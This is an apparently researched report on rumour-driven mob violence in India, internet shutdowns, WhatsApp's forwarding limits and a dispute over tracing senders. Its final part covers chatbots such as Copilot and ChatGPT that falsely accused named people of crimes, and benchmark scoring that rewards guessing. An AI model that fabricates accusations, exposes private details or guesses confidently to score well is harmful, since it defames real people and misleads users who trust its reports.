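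Assaults rose where fast internet arrived, and so did riots and mob violence by supporters of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that governs India. Riots and mob violence by supporters of the secular Indian National Congress did not rise. Only a small number of villages had any of this violence, so a few extreme people may account for the increase.

Better-connected places might simply have more of their violence reported. Matzat replies that better reporting should also have increased recorded violence by Congress supporters and recorded peaceful protests, but neither rose. This is a reasonable answer, though it doesn't rule out that reporters were more interested in violence by BJP supporters.

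Matzat found a wider effect in Jharkhand, the state where the kidnapping killings of 2017 began. Village heads there allocate days of paid work under a national welfare scheme. Among villages with a non-Muslim head, Muslims received 12.5% fewer days in those with fast internet than in nearby villages without it. Among villages with a Muslim head, they received 29.2% more. Fast internet seems to have made both Muslim and non-Muslim heads favour their own group. Matzat found no sign that it had changed Muslims' wealth relative to other people's, which makes economic rivalry a less likely explanation.

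Fast internet brings films, news and messages of every kind, so the study cannot show which content caused the harm. The study also concerns hostility between religious groups, whereas the LSE interviews found no clear religious pattern in attacks over kidnapping rumours. Counts of violence by party supporters would miss most of those attacks.

*Spatial and historical drivers of fake news diffusion* (Abraham, Lanzara and colleagues, 2024) studied the spread of specific false stories, but not their effect on violence. On 30 March 2020, officials and politicians publicly blamed a Muslim religious gathering in Delhi for spreading the coronavirus. The researchers took keywords from stories that the fact-checking site AltNews had found to be false, most of which claimed that Muslims were infecting others on purpose. Tweets with such stories made up about 0.1% of the tweets in their data in the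 week before 30 March, 2.8% on 31 March and 3.3% on 1 April.

The stories spread more in districts near Delhi. A district about 560 kilometres closer than another had 1.09 more of these tweets a day, compared with an average of 3.38 in the week after the announcement. Districts that Muslim forces had attacked between the years 1000 and 1757 had about one more a day than districts with no such history. Distance mattered even though Twitter users can read tweets from anywhere, perhaps partly because people near Delhi had more personal ties there. Both results suggest that local conditions affect how far a false accusation spreads. This is one reason counts of messages and counts of attacks can rise together without one causing the other.

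### Shutting down the internet

If online messages cause violence, cutting internet access might prevent it. Indian authorities often give this reason for internet shutdowns, and those in Dhule imposed a one-day shutdown after the Rainpada killings. Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, reports that India's state governments had carried out about half of the world's known network shutdowns, which he defines as large, deliberate disruptions of the internet, mobile phone service or social media.

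He found that shutdowns were associated with increases in violent collective action much more than in non-violent action. He argues that a peaceful march takes more planning and communication than a riot, so people who cannot coordinate turn to violence. When the state also used violence during a shutdown, non-violent action became more common.

Governments order shutdowns when they see or expect trouble, so Rydzak's association could appear even if shutdowns had no effect on riots or reduced them somewhat. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Bayesian Analysis of Collective Action and Internet Shutdowns in India* (2022) models this reverse direction, in which the probability of a shutdown depends on riots and protests.

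In a preliminary paper, *Disconnecting Dissent*, Schiller (2024) tries to get around this problem by using differences in phone mast coverage. When officials shut down the internet in a district, some areas inside it still receive a signal from long-range masts in the next district. The areas that lose the internet and those that keep it are therefore under the same order, issued for the same reason. Schiller compared riots in the seven days before and after each shutdown, using 128 areas that lost their connection and 102 that kept it. He found that losing the connection increased riots.

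This is better evidence than Rydzak's, but it also has weaknesses. The areas that kept a signal had more people on average than those that lost it (about 636,000 against 465,000), and may have differed in other ways. The masts' range shows where people could have connected, but not whether they did. Schiller also left out Jammu and Kashmir, where shutdowns have been especially long and frequent.

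A study of Koo, a social network popular with Hindu nationalists, seems to point the other way. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports that the researchers analysed more than 22 million posts and found that hateful ones preceded attacks on Muslims and Christians. During government internet shutdowns, posts and attacks were no longer statistically connected. That supports the idea that online speech contributes to some attacks, but it does not show that shutdowns reduce the total. Attacks could continue at the same rate or increase for reasons unrelated to the posts.

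The German outages may also be a poor guide to what a shutdown would do. They were technical faults, usually at times when no crowd had gathered. An Indian shutdown often comes during unrest, people know that the government ordered it, and those already on the street can spread a rumour by word of mouth. *Silencing Bytes*, a study of shutdowns meant to stop misinformation in Kashmir, Manipur and Haryana, describes how people set up other channels of communication. In Karbi Anglong, the attack followed the accusation within two hours, so officials would have had to order a shutdown almost at once.

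Shutdowns harm everyone in the area. Schiller cites a count of 84 shutdowns in India in 2022, which affected 120 million people. Guaranteed work, subsidised food and other services in India often depend on online systems or biometric checks, so a shutdown can leave poor families without wages or food. If the shutdown includes phone service, a person facing a mob cannot call the police.

A shutdown also blocks corrections. It would have cut off the WhatsApp groups that the Dhule police used to warn villages about false rumours. People then depend more on official sources, which can be wrong. After one attack, for example, police in Sri Lanka wrongly named a Brown University student as a terrorist, and the country's media repeated the mistake, according to ThePrint. On the present evidence, a general shutdown is a poor way to stop a rumour, because it is certain to do some harm and may increase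 the violence it is meant to prevent.

### From hostile media to a single accusation

Most of these studies compare the amount of violence in places where hostile messages were more or less likely to arrive. They support the claim that reach matters, but they don't separate the steps between reach and attack. The Rwandan results add some evidence about gathering, since militias recruited people in villages that the signal did not reach. Belief is the least tested step. None of the main studies measured whether people thought a particular claim was true, and RTLM's promises of impunity could have drawn in people who didn't believe it. The evidence about targets consists of individual cases in which RTLM named someone who later died, and no one has estimated how many of them would have survived without the broadcast.

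The studies also mostly measure long exposure. RTLM broadcast throughout a genocide that lasted about a hundred days, and some of the villages in Matzat's study had had broadband for years. A single false accusation is far less exposure. It might have almost no effect without hostility built up by earlier messages, or a large effect in a town that was already afraid. None of the estimates, including the 10% in Rwanda and the 70% in Germany, measures the chance that one accusation leads to an attack, and none concerns text written by a language model.

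Newer work has narrowed this gap only a little. Adhya (2026), in *Conflict, Economic Activities and the Internet*, studied the aftermath of religious riots in India. The riots reduced light at night, a rough measure of economic activity, by about 20% in the following year, and the loss was greater where mobile internet was faster. Adhya suggests that faster connections spread hateful accounts of the riots, which would contribute to lasting division and perhaps to later violence. He also cites Ahmed and others (2025), who found more Hindu–Muslim violence up to 1992 in areas with greater exposure to a television version of the Ramayana, a Hindu epic, in 1987–88. A religious drama accuses no living person of a crime, so media can apparently raise the risk of violence just by strengthening group loyalty.

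A closer test would follow one false accusation with a known starting time and compare communities it reached with others it missed by accident, for instance because of a local outage. Because killings are so rare, researchers would need to study many such accusations or count threats and gathering crowds as well as deaths. For accusations made by a chatbot, they would also need records of who read the answer and whom they told.

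## WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages

WhatsApp responded to the killings in India by making forwarding slower from July 2018. This was a milder measure than a shutdown and left the rest of the service unchanged. The limits apply to both true and false messages because the company cannot read them.

### From a label to a one-chat limit

Poynter (2018) reported that WhatsApp began labeling forwarded messages on 10 July 2018. WhatsApp meant the label to help people see whether a friend had written a warning or only passed it on. Neowin's *Facebook introduces labeling to forwarded messages in WhatsApp* pointed out that anyone could probably avoid the label by copying and pasting the text into another chat.

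India's information technology ministry pressed WhatsApp to do more, warning on 19 July that it could face legal action for abetting the violence if it remained a "mute spectator", according to Sturdee (2018), in *WhatsApp curbs India service after lynchings*. Almost at once, WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a limit of five chats at a time in India, where people forwarded more than anywhere else, and the removal of the quick forward button beside photos and videos there. The limit elsewhere was 20 chats, a spokesperson told Poynter (2018).

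WhatsApp extended the cap of five to all countries in January 2019. Later that year it added a double arrow to messages that people had forwarded many times, and in April 2020 it limited these to one chat at a time, as Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) explains. Since May 2022, users can forward an already forwarded message to only one group at a time, according to the company's answers in Mozilla's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*. Posts from channels, which broadcast to followers, have a cap of five people or groups, and each forwarded copy links back to the channel.

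Each cap applies to a single use of the forward button. Under a cap of five, someone determined to reach 20 chats can do so by forwarding the message four times, though the extra effort may deter more casual users.

### Counting forwards without reading the message

WhatsApp's servers can't read an encrypted message, but the app on the recipient's phone can, because it has to display it. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* describes a hidden counter inside each message. The counter goes up each time someone forwards the message, but it doesn't record who wrote the message or who sent it before. When the count reaches five, the app shows the double arrow and applies the stricter limit.

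WhatsApp's forwarding counter measures the length of a chain of forwards, not the number of copies. If one person forwards a rumour to 100 groups and nobody there passes it on, every copy has a count of one. If five people in turn forward it to a single friend, the last copy counts as highly forwarded, although hardly anyone has seen it. The count restarts at zero when someone pastes the text into a new message, or saves a video and uploads it as new.

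The labels are also easy to misread. In Loughborough University's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging*, frequent users tended to associate them with popular content and jokes rather than possible falsehood. WhatsApp told Mozilla that it had tested several versions and that more complex wording could work less well, particularly for people who read poorly. That concern is fair in places like Rainpada, but a villager who cannot read has little reason to doubt a video of a kidnapping just because it carries an arrow.

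### An epidemic model of rumours

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) treated a false message as an infection. They used open invitation links to join public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and collected members' posts from 60 days before each country's election to 15 days after. They followed images from group to group because people usually pass them on unaltered. Software gave similar images the same digital fingerprint, and the team tracked 784,000 distinct images.

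| Country | Groups | Users | Share of groups in the largest connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 414 | 17,465 | 65.2% |
| India | 5,839 | 362,739 | 92.6% |
| Indonesia | 217 | 8,388 | 55.3% |

Two groups count as connected if they share a member. In all three countries, the average distance between connected groups was only about three steps.

The model puts each user in one of three states. A susceptible user has not received the message. An exposed user belongs to a group where someone posted it, but has not shared it. An infected user has shared it. The simulation starts with one randomly chosen infected user, who posts the message to a limited number of groups, exposing everyone in them. Each exposed user then has some probability of sharing it, and the process repeats until the message stops spreading or everyone has shared it.

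Melo and colleagues ran the model with caps of 5, 20 and 256 groups, the last being WhatsApp's original limit. Exposure grew very fast under all three, and a message could infect the whole network within 60 rounds. Lower caps slowed the spread, but a message that many people wanted to share still got through. The paper's results section reports a tenfold reduction in speed, while its conclusion reports a delay of up to a factor of a hundred compared with the cap of 256.

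Slowing a message could be enough to contain it if people lost interest before it spread, and 80% of the images lasted no more than two days. The researchers therefore also simulated a message with a limited life, and one that lasted 100 rounds exposed more than half the users. They then converted rounds into minutes, using the real gaps between posts of the same image. With a cap of five and a fixed sharing rate of one in ten, 60% of the Indian users were exposed within 200 minutes. The message took about two days to reach half the users in Brazil and more than two weeks to infect 80% in Indonesia. The spread in India was so fast partly because automated, spam-like posting shortened the gaps between posts.

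These are election groups, where strangers gather to spread political material, and a rumour would probably move more slowly among relatives and neighbours. But the model defines the cap as the largest number of groups that a sharer can infect, whereas a real user can forward the message again. The simulations also don't go below a cap of five, so they don't directly test the later one-chat limit.

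### How a cap changes the arithmetic

An example with made-up numbers shows why one cap only delays a rumour while another could end it. Suppose every group has 50 members. In each group the rumour reaches, one member (2%) forwards it once, to as many groups as the cap allows, and half of those groups have already seen it.

| Cap | New groups per sharer | New groups in the third round |
|---|---|---|
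| 20 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | about 16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | about 0.1 |

With a cap of five, the rumour keeps growing but takes eight rounds instead of three to reach 1,000 new groups in a single round. With a cap of one, each round is smaller than the last, and the rumour reaches two groups on average, including the first.

Small changes in behaviour can undo this effect. If every sharer forwards the message twice, each reaches one new group on average and the rumour no longer shrinks. The same happens if a quarter of sharers paste the text into five groups and the rest forward it to one.

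Large groups matter even more. If 2% of a 1,000-person group share a rumour, that is 20 people. If each of them forwards it to one group, and half of those groups are new, it reaches ten new groups, as many as a group of 50 reached under the old cap of 20. WhatsApp has raised the maximum group size from 256 to 1,024 members and added communities, which make it easier to post to several groups at once. *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* concludes that some of the earlier restrictions were "just for the sake of appearances". This is too harsh if most groups stay well below the maximum, and the share of members who forward messages may be smaller in very large groups. But WhatsApp did loosen its limit on group size after tightening its limit on forwarding.

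### What happened to forwarding

Meta reports that the earlier limits reduced the total number of forwards worldwide by 25%. About two weeks after the one-chat limit of April 2020, the company said that highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

Both figures compare forwarding before and after a change, without a group of users who kept the old rule. Meta introduced the limit behind the second figure because forwarding had risen sharply in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, and some of that rise might have faded anyway. If some people switched from forwarding messages to pasting them, the figures also overstate how much sharing fell. A drop of 70% in two weeks is still hard to explain without the limit. But the figures count messages of every kind, and WhatsApp cannot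 say how much of the drop was in false messages.

Mozilla asked WhatsApp to add a pause before users could forward messages during elections. WhatsApp refused, arguing that more friction would mainly affect harmless messages and that country-specific rules would be hard to apply. The second reason is weaker, because in 2018 WhatsApp gave India its own forwarding cap for six months.

Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and concluded that users could easily get round the limits. They found that 59% of the duplicates of content that WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times lacked the flag. Some of these copies may not be evasion, since WhatsApp doesn't flag a copy whose own chain is shorter than five forwards, but the recipient sees no flag either way.

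Public groups are a small part of WhatsApp, and researchers cannot join private ones through a link, so they have begun asking users to donate their data. Participants choose which groups to share, and software removes names, phone numbers and faces before the data is stored. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) describes donations from India and Brazil in which only about 1% of messages were highly forwarded, though Indian users received many more forwards of all kinds.

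Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, used a much larger data donation from 3,500 people in villages across the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. It covers 5,953 groups and more than 5 million messages from October 2023 to June 2024, years after WhatsApp introduced its strictest limits. About 76% of the messages with a recorded forwarding count had never been forwarded, and 1.5%, or about 74,000 messages, had reached a count of five or more. A professional fact-checker reviewed 2,019 highly forwarded items from the first three months and classed 401 of them, about a fifth, as misinformation.

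The researchers could see when an item appeared in a donated group, but not which group it had come from. They inferred the likely path from the timing, then estimated the shape of the full forwarding tree, assuming they had seen 2% of it. For misinformation, each group passed the item to 3.68 others on average, through 4.86 layers. For ordinary viral messages, such as greetings and religious posts, the averages were 3.47 groups and 4.77 layers. The small difference in the number of groups compounds with each layer.

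The differences are also small compared with the possible error. When Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated trees of known shape, it misjudged the depth of the shorter ones by 17–25%. The estimated depths of misinformation and ordinary viral messages differ by 2%. The difference could still be real if the method errs in the same direction for both. A safer conclusion is that widely shared items of every kind still move from each group to several others. The one-chat limit does not prevent this, because more than one member of a group can forward the same item, and the typical donated group had 104 members.

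### Corrections that do not arrive

Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, studied what people said in reply to such messages. They collected 1,391 highly forwarded messages from users in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Misinformation made up more than 25% of the viral messages from India, about 30% of those from Indonesia and 10% of those from Colombia. Thirty-one young Hindu men donated the Indian messages. They came from a village in Jharkhand, in an area with frequent mob violence. No Muslims from the village took part, so the Indian figure describes the men's phones and not the whole village.

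Across all three countries, group members challenged false claims only a few times, even though many of the claims were old and fact-checkers had already disproved them. The encouraging results of Badrinathan and colleagues may therefore not carry over to WhatsApp groups. Their newsreader delivered the correction to every intended listener, but in a group somebody has to contradict a friend or an elder in front of the others, and the LSE interviews had already found people keeping quiet out of respect.

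*Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* proposes checking images on the user's phone, so that WhatsApp would not need to see the message. The app would store a list of digital fingerprints of images that fact-checkers had found to be false. When a user was about to send one of these images, the app would show a warning or limit further sharing. Such a list might have caught the edited film from Karachi that circulated in Tamil Nadu in 2018, a year after BOOM exposed it. It would not have caught a new accusation like the one against Das and Nath. The list's value would also depend on who controlled it, since they could add images that were merely unwelcome.

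### Whether the limits reduced the killings

No study seems to have tested whether the forwarding limits prevented killings. The epidemic model and the later measurements concern the spread of messages and contain no data on attacks. The size of any fall in killings is also uncertain, because IndiaSpend's count of 33 deaths stops in July 2018, the month the cap began.

Several things besides the forwarding cap could have discouraged later attacks. Three days after the "forwarded" label appeared, a crowd of more than 2,000 in Karnataka beat a 27-year-old software engineer to death because he and his friends had offered chocolates to children. WhatsApp announced the cap six days later. By then, Sturdee reports, the authorities had begun awareness campaigns and patrols and had cut off the internet in some areas, WhatsApp had bought full-page newspaper advertisements about false messages, and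 the Supreme Court had told the government to pass a law against lynching. Police in several states were also making mass arrests, and many people first learned from news coverage that the kidnappers did not exist.

WhatsApp also acted when the killings were at their worst. Panics of this kind rise and fall, so a measure introduced at the peak will usually appear to work. The later record is mixed. Kidnapping rumours went viral again in November 2018, four months after the Indian cap began, and the Palghar killings took place in the same month that WhatsApp introduced the one-chat limit.

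Nor does a fall in forwarding translate directly into a fall in danger, because a village needs to receive a rumour only once. Suppose that a village would receive five copies on average and that the copies arrive independently. The chance that at least one arrives is 99.3%. With 25% fewer copies it is still 97.6%, and with 70% fewer it is 78%. For a village that would receive only 0.1 copies on average, a 25% cut lowers the chance from 9.5% to 7.2%, or by about a quarter. So limits should help most at the edge of a rumour's range and least where everyone is already talking about it. (Real copies are not independent, which makes the exact figures less important than the pattern.)

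Slowing a rumour may still help if somebody uses the extra time to warn people, who otherwise just hear it a little later. If a rumour takes three days to cross a district instead of one, police who run WhatsApp groups like those in Dhule have two more days to warn the villages.

A proper test would need places that had different limits at the same time. This happened once, from July 2018 to January 2019, when WhatsApp capped forwards at five in India and 20 in neighbouring countries. Researchers could compare threats, crowd gatherings and killings in districts on either side of India's borders during those months.

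### The dispute over tracing the first sender

In the same July 2018 statement, the Indian ministry asked WhatsApp to make inflammatory messages traceable at officials' request, which forwarding limits could not do. WhatsApp replied that messages would remain end-to-end encrypted.

In 2021 the government put the demand into law. Rule 4(2) of its new rules for internet companies requires large messaging services to make the first sender of a message identifiable if a court, or an authorised official acting under India's interception rules, orders it (Money9, *If told to break encryption will pack up WhatsApp warns govt*). The government argues that it needs this power to curb disinformation and objectionable content (Agarwal, 2024, *WhatsApp has threatened to exit India if asked to break end-to-end encryption*). That argument is easy to understand after the killings, because police could arrest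 the men who appeared in videos of an attack, but nobody could say who had edited the Karachi film or added the claim about 52 missing children.

WhatsApp sued the Indian government in Delhi in May 2021, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal powers (Reuters, *Indian government exceeded powers with encryption-breaking rule*, The Express Tribune, 2021). The company also says that tracing messages would violate the rights to privacy and free speech. For example, it says tracing could put journalists and activists at risk, and clients might stop confiding in their lawyers (Bar and Bench, *Making messages traceable is against privacy, free speech*). An order might concern a single message, but WhatsApp cannot know in advance which one, so it would have to be able to trace all of them. The hidden counter would not be enough because it doesn't identify anyone.

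At a hearing in April 2024, the company's lawyer, Tejas Karia, told the judges that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes". More than 400 million people in India used the service at the time, according to Outlook Business' *Will WhatsApp Shut Down In India?*, so its withdrawal would hurt both sides.

Tracing would also be less useful against kidnapping rumours than the government suggests, because the first person to send a message on WhatsApp often didn't invent it. The Karachi film came from a charity, and anyone who downloads a video or pastes a text becomes the first sender of a new chain. Liu and colleagues note that the same content can enter WhatsApp by two separate routes, so even a complete record might lead back to several people. Some of them would be frightened parents who believed the message. Tracing might deter people who invent accusations deliberately, provided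 they expect the police to use it. It would seldom stop an attack under way. In Karbi Anglong, the police named a suspect without it, because he had allegedly told the villagers the lie in person.

The judges had still not decided between the two sides in 2026, according to Naregal (2026), in *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?*. In 2024 they accepted that privacy was important but said a balance was needed, particularly in cases of communal violence, Editorji's *WhatsApp's big warning* reported. They set the next hearing for 14 August and were waiting for other courts to transfer related petitions to Delhi, as the Supreme Court had ordered. Naregal looks for an answer in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a case at the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments do not bind Indian courts.

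## How language models come to accuse real people

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a journalist from the German city of Tübingen, filed a criminal complaint after Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, called him a child abuser. The public prosecutor's office declined to press charges because the author of the accusations wasn't a real person, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*.

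### Martin Bernklau and the crimes he covered

Bernklau had reported on trials at the Tübingen district court for decades and also wrote a culture blog. He wanted to know how readers had received his articles, so he typed his name and town into Copilot. He reads out some of the answers in a German television report, which has a translated transcript on the video platform alugha. In one answer, Martin Bernklau was a 54-year-old man charged with abusing children. In another, he was a 37-year-old drug addict with a criminal record who had escaped and taken a hostage. Other answers described him as an undertaker who exploited grieving women.

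The two ages suggest that Copilot took the details of several defendants from court reports and attached the reporter's name to all of them. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* confirms that the crimes were those of defendants in cases he had covered.

In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, explains that a language model learns which words tend to appear together in its training text. Bernklau's byline appeared on many articles about abuse, violence and fraud, so words about those crimes became likely to follow his name in an answer. Articles seldom say that the reporter is not the defendant, because human readers know what a byline is. German newspapers also often withhold defendants' surnames, so the reporter's may be the only full name in the article.

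Thorne inferred the cause from Copilot's answers and did not examine Copilot itself. Bernd Korz, the head of alugha, said in the television report that Copilot combined results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with a language model. The mistake could therefore have come from the training text or from a bad summary of articles that Bing had just found, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

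Copilot also gave Bernklau's real address and telephone number, and directions to his home. When he asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot replied that it was unfortunate that "someone with such a criminal past" had a family. Unlike the rumour in Acatlán, a single Copilot answer combined an accusation of a crime that enrages people with directions to the accused man's home. Reports of the case mention no threats against him, and Bernklau himself was the first person known to have read the accusations.

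After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the false answers about the journalist disappeared, but they returned after three days. By September 2024, Microsoft had written a fixed reply to questions about the case, explaining the error and stating that the journalist was innocent. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that his attempt at legal action initially failed.

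### Swapped roles, merged namesakes and invented sources

Copilot wrongly identified Bernklau as the culprit in a real crime that he had covered as a reporter. ChatGPT made a similar error about Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, who had helped to expose a bribery scandal linked to Australia's central bank. According to Sands (2023), in *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?*, ChatGPT's answers included false claims that Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and gone to prison. The model may have described a whistleblower as a criminal because most people named in articles about a bribery case are suspects.

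Fortune (2023) reported that Hood learned of the claim from his constituents. People who ask a language model about a local mayor mostly live near him, and the model can give many of them the same false answer separately.

Accounts differ on how Hood's dispute with OpenAI ended. He threatened to sue the company in 2023, and later told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that he had dropped the case largely because of the cost. Willison (2024) writes in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the two sides settled out of court. Hood's account is the better evidence, though OpenAI also blocked his name in ChatGPT.

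ChatGPT accused Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. TechSpot calls the scandal non-existent too, so there was no real event for ChatGPT to misread. The only known outcome is that OpenAI blocked Turley's name as well.

A model can also mix up the biographies of people who share a name. A writer for The Decoder found this error when looking up people on Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. Terrorist watch lists made the same kind of error before chatbots did, confusing David Mayer, an American theatre historian living in Britain, with a Chechen member of Islamic State who sometimes used that name.

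These errors differ in how easily a sceptical reader can catch them. A search for the article about Turley would have found nothing. A search for Hood and bribery would have found many real articles containing his name, which a hurried reader might have taken as confirmation. When a model merges two people who share a name, the article may be accurate but about the other person, so the reader has to compare ages, towns or photographs.

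### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the most developed explanation of hallucination. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

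Their argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Suppose that the same model also had to sort statements into true and false, half of each. Kalai and colleagues prove that its errors when writing are tied to its errors when sorting:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

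The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text, and the first stage of training tends to make it small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.5%. If the training text doesn't reveal certain people's birthdays, the model can't tell true dates from false ones any better than a coin toss, which has an error rate of 50%. The formula then gives an error rate of more than 99% when the model writes about those birthdays.

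Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. The number of facts that appear there exactly once gives a rough estimate of how many others never appear, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of them wrong after pretraining. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often, but the risk of error is much greater for someone mentioned only in an obituary or a local news story. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, adds that models often group rarely mentioned people together and may invent details when the question does little to distinguish them.

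This explanation fits invented accusations better than it fits the cases of Bernklau and Hood. Articles had repeatedly linked both men to the crimes and correctly described their roles. Kalai and colleagues put errors that a model makes despite having enough data in a separate category. Their example is counting the letters in a word, which DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and DeepSeek's later reasoning model did reliably. If swapped roles belong in that category, better models should make fewer of these errors, but people who are rarely mentioned would still be at risk of invented accusations.

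Hallucination is avoidable under this theory, since a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could make a chatbot say "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

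Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. The expected score of a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × c

On most tests c is zero, so a guess is worth p and always beats "I don't know", however unlikely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and setting the penalty at t ÷ (1 − t). Guessing then pays only when p is greater than t. (For a threshold of 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

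| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An accusation probably needs a higher threshold than any of these. If wrongly calling someone a child abuser does 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the model should stay silent unless it is more than 99% sure. Kalai and colleagues think penalties based on real harm would be impractical because harm depends on the product and its users. In their theory, a wrong birthday and an invented murder are also equal errors.

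The people who rate answers during training may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that they often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training rewards a confident tone whether or not the content is true. This would continue even if every test changed its scoring. Three of the four researchers who wrote "Why Language Models Hallucinate" worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an account that blames the whole industry's tests. The paper's arithmetic holds regardless, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the scoring causes.

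### What search fixes and what it adds

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which gives the model text about people its training barely covered. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), OpenAI changed ChatGPT to search current news after it falsely described the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen as the murderer of two of his sons. Search also helped Bernklau in the end. After German television covered his case, The Decoder's writer asked Copilot about him, and it used that coverage to describe him as the victim of false claims.

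The same answer cited videos of the Nuremberg trials, the opening of a Hitler museum and a footballer singing the national anthem. Only one of the four linked videos came from Bernklau. Readers can mistake the existence of a linked page for evidence that it supports the claim.

Search adds its own errors because the model still has to work out which of several namesakes a page concerns and who did what. It can also pick up rumours as people post them. Kalai and colleagues note that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Such errors persist. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a court in Aachen had barred false claims about a senior doctor in Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine.

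Legal questions are a rough comparison for questions about real people. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that look up legal texts before answering. The worst system, built on the small model Llama3-8B, hallucinated in 46.6% of its answers to questions that required explaining a rule in European data protection law. A system using GPT-5 did much better, so the model matters as well as the search. Some questions contained a false assumption, such as a legal duty that doesn't exist, which the system had to reject before answering. The question "What was he convicted of?" also contains a false assumption if the man has no conviction.

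### How often current models accuse people falsely

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how often the leading chatbots falsely accuse real people of crimes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes the closest test. Before release, the models' developers used a two-step prompt to try to draw out details of a lawsuit that had never happened. They also checked whether the models would produce a partly correct biography that identified a private person but gave false details about their life. Results varied widely between languages and names. The models refused the "vast majority" of attempts, and their remaining answers carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person.

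This is encouraging, but it covers one family of models, and a lawsuit doesn't always allege a crime. The variation between languages is worrying because a model that refuses in English might comply in a language its developers tested less.

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) reports a much higher error rate for a different task. A language model wrote an autobiography of a real woman, and the researchers checked each scene against records of her life. On 96.7% of the days it covered, the text included at least one scene that the records did not support. However, a memoir calls for vivid detail, and a scene missing from the records is not necessarily false. The figure also covers only one woman's life and does not concern crime, but it does show how readily a model fills gaps in a real person's past when asked for a story.

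Rare accusations are also hard to count. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses someone in one of every 100,000 answers about named people. A test of 1,000 questions would have only a 1% chance of finding a case, and testers would need about 300,000 questions for a 95% chance. Yet if users asked ten million such questions a day, the chatbot would make about 100 false accusations daily. A clean result on a small test is therefore weak evidence of safety. The few famous cases are also a poor guide to the total, because most people never learn what a chatbot has told others about them.

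### Blocked names and other remedies

OpenAI's bluntest remedy was to stop ChatGPT from producing certain names. A report in the AI Incident Database describes a fixed filter that checked the model's output before the user saw it and replaced the answer with an error message if it contained one of those names. By late 2024 users had found six names that triggered it: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. Benj Edwards, the journalist who wrote the report, said in a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* that the filter dated back to Hood's complaint in April 2023.

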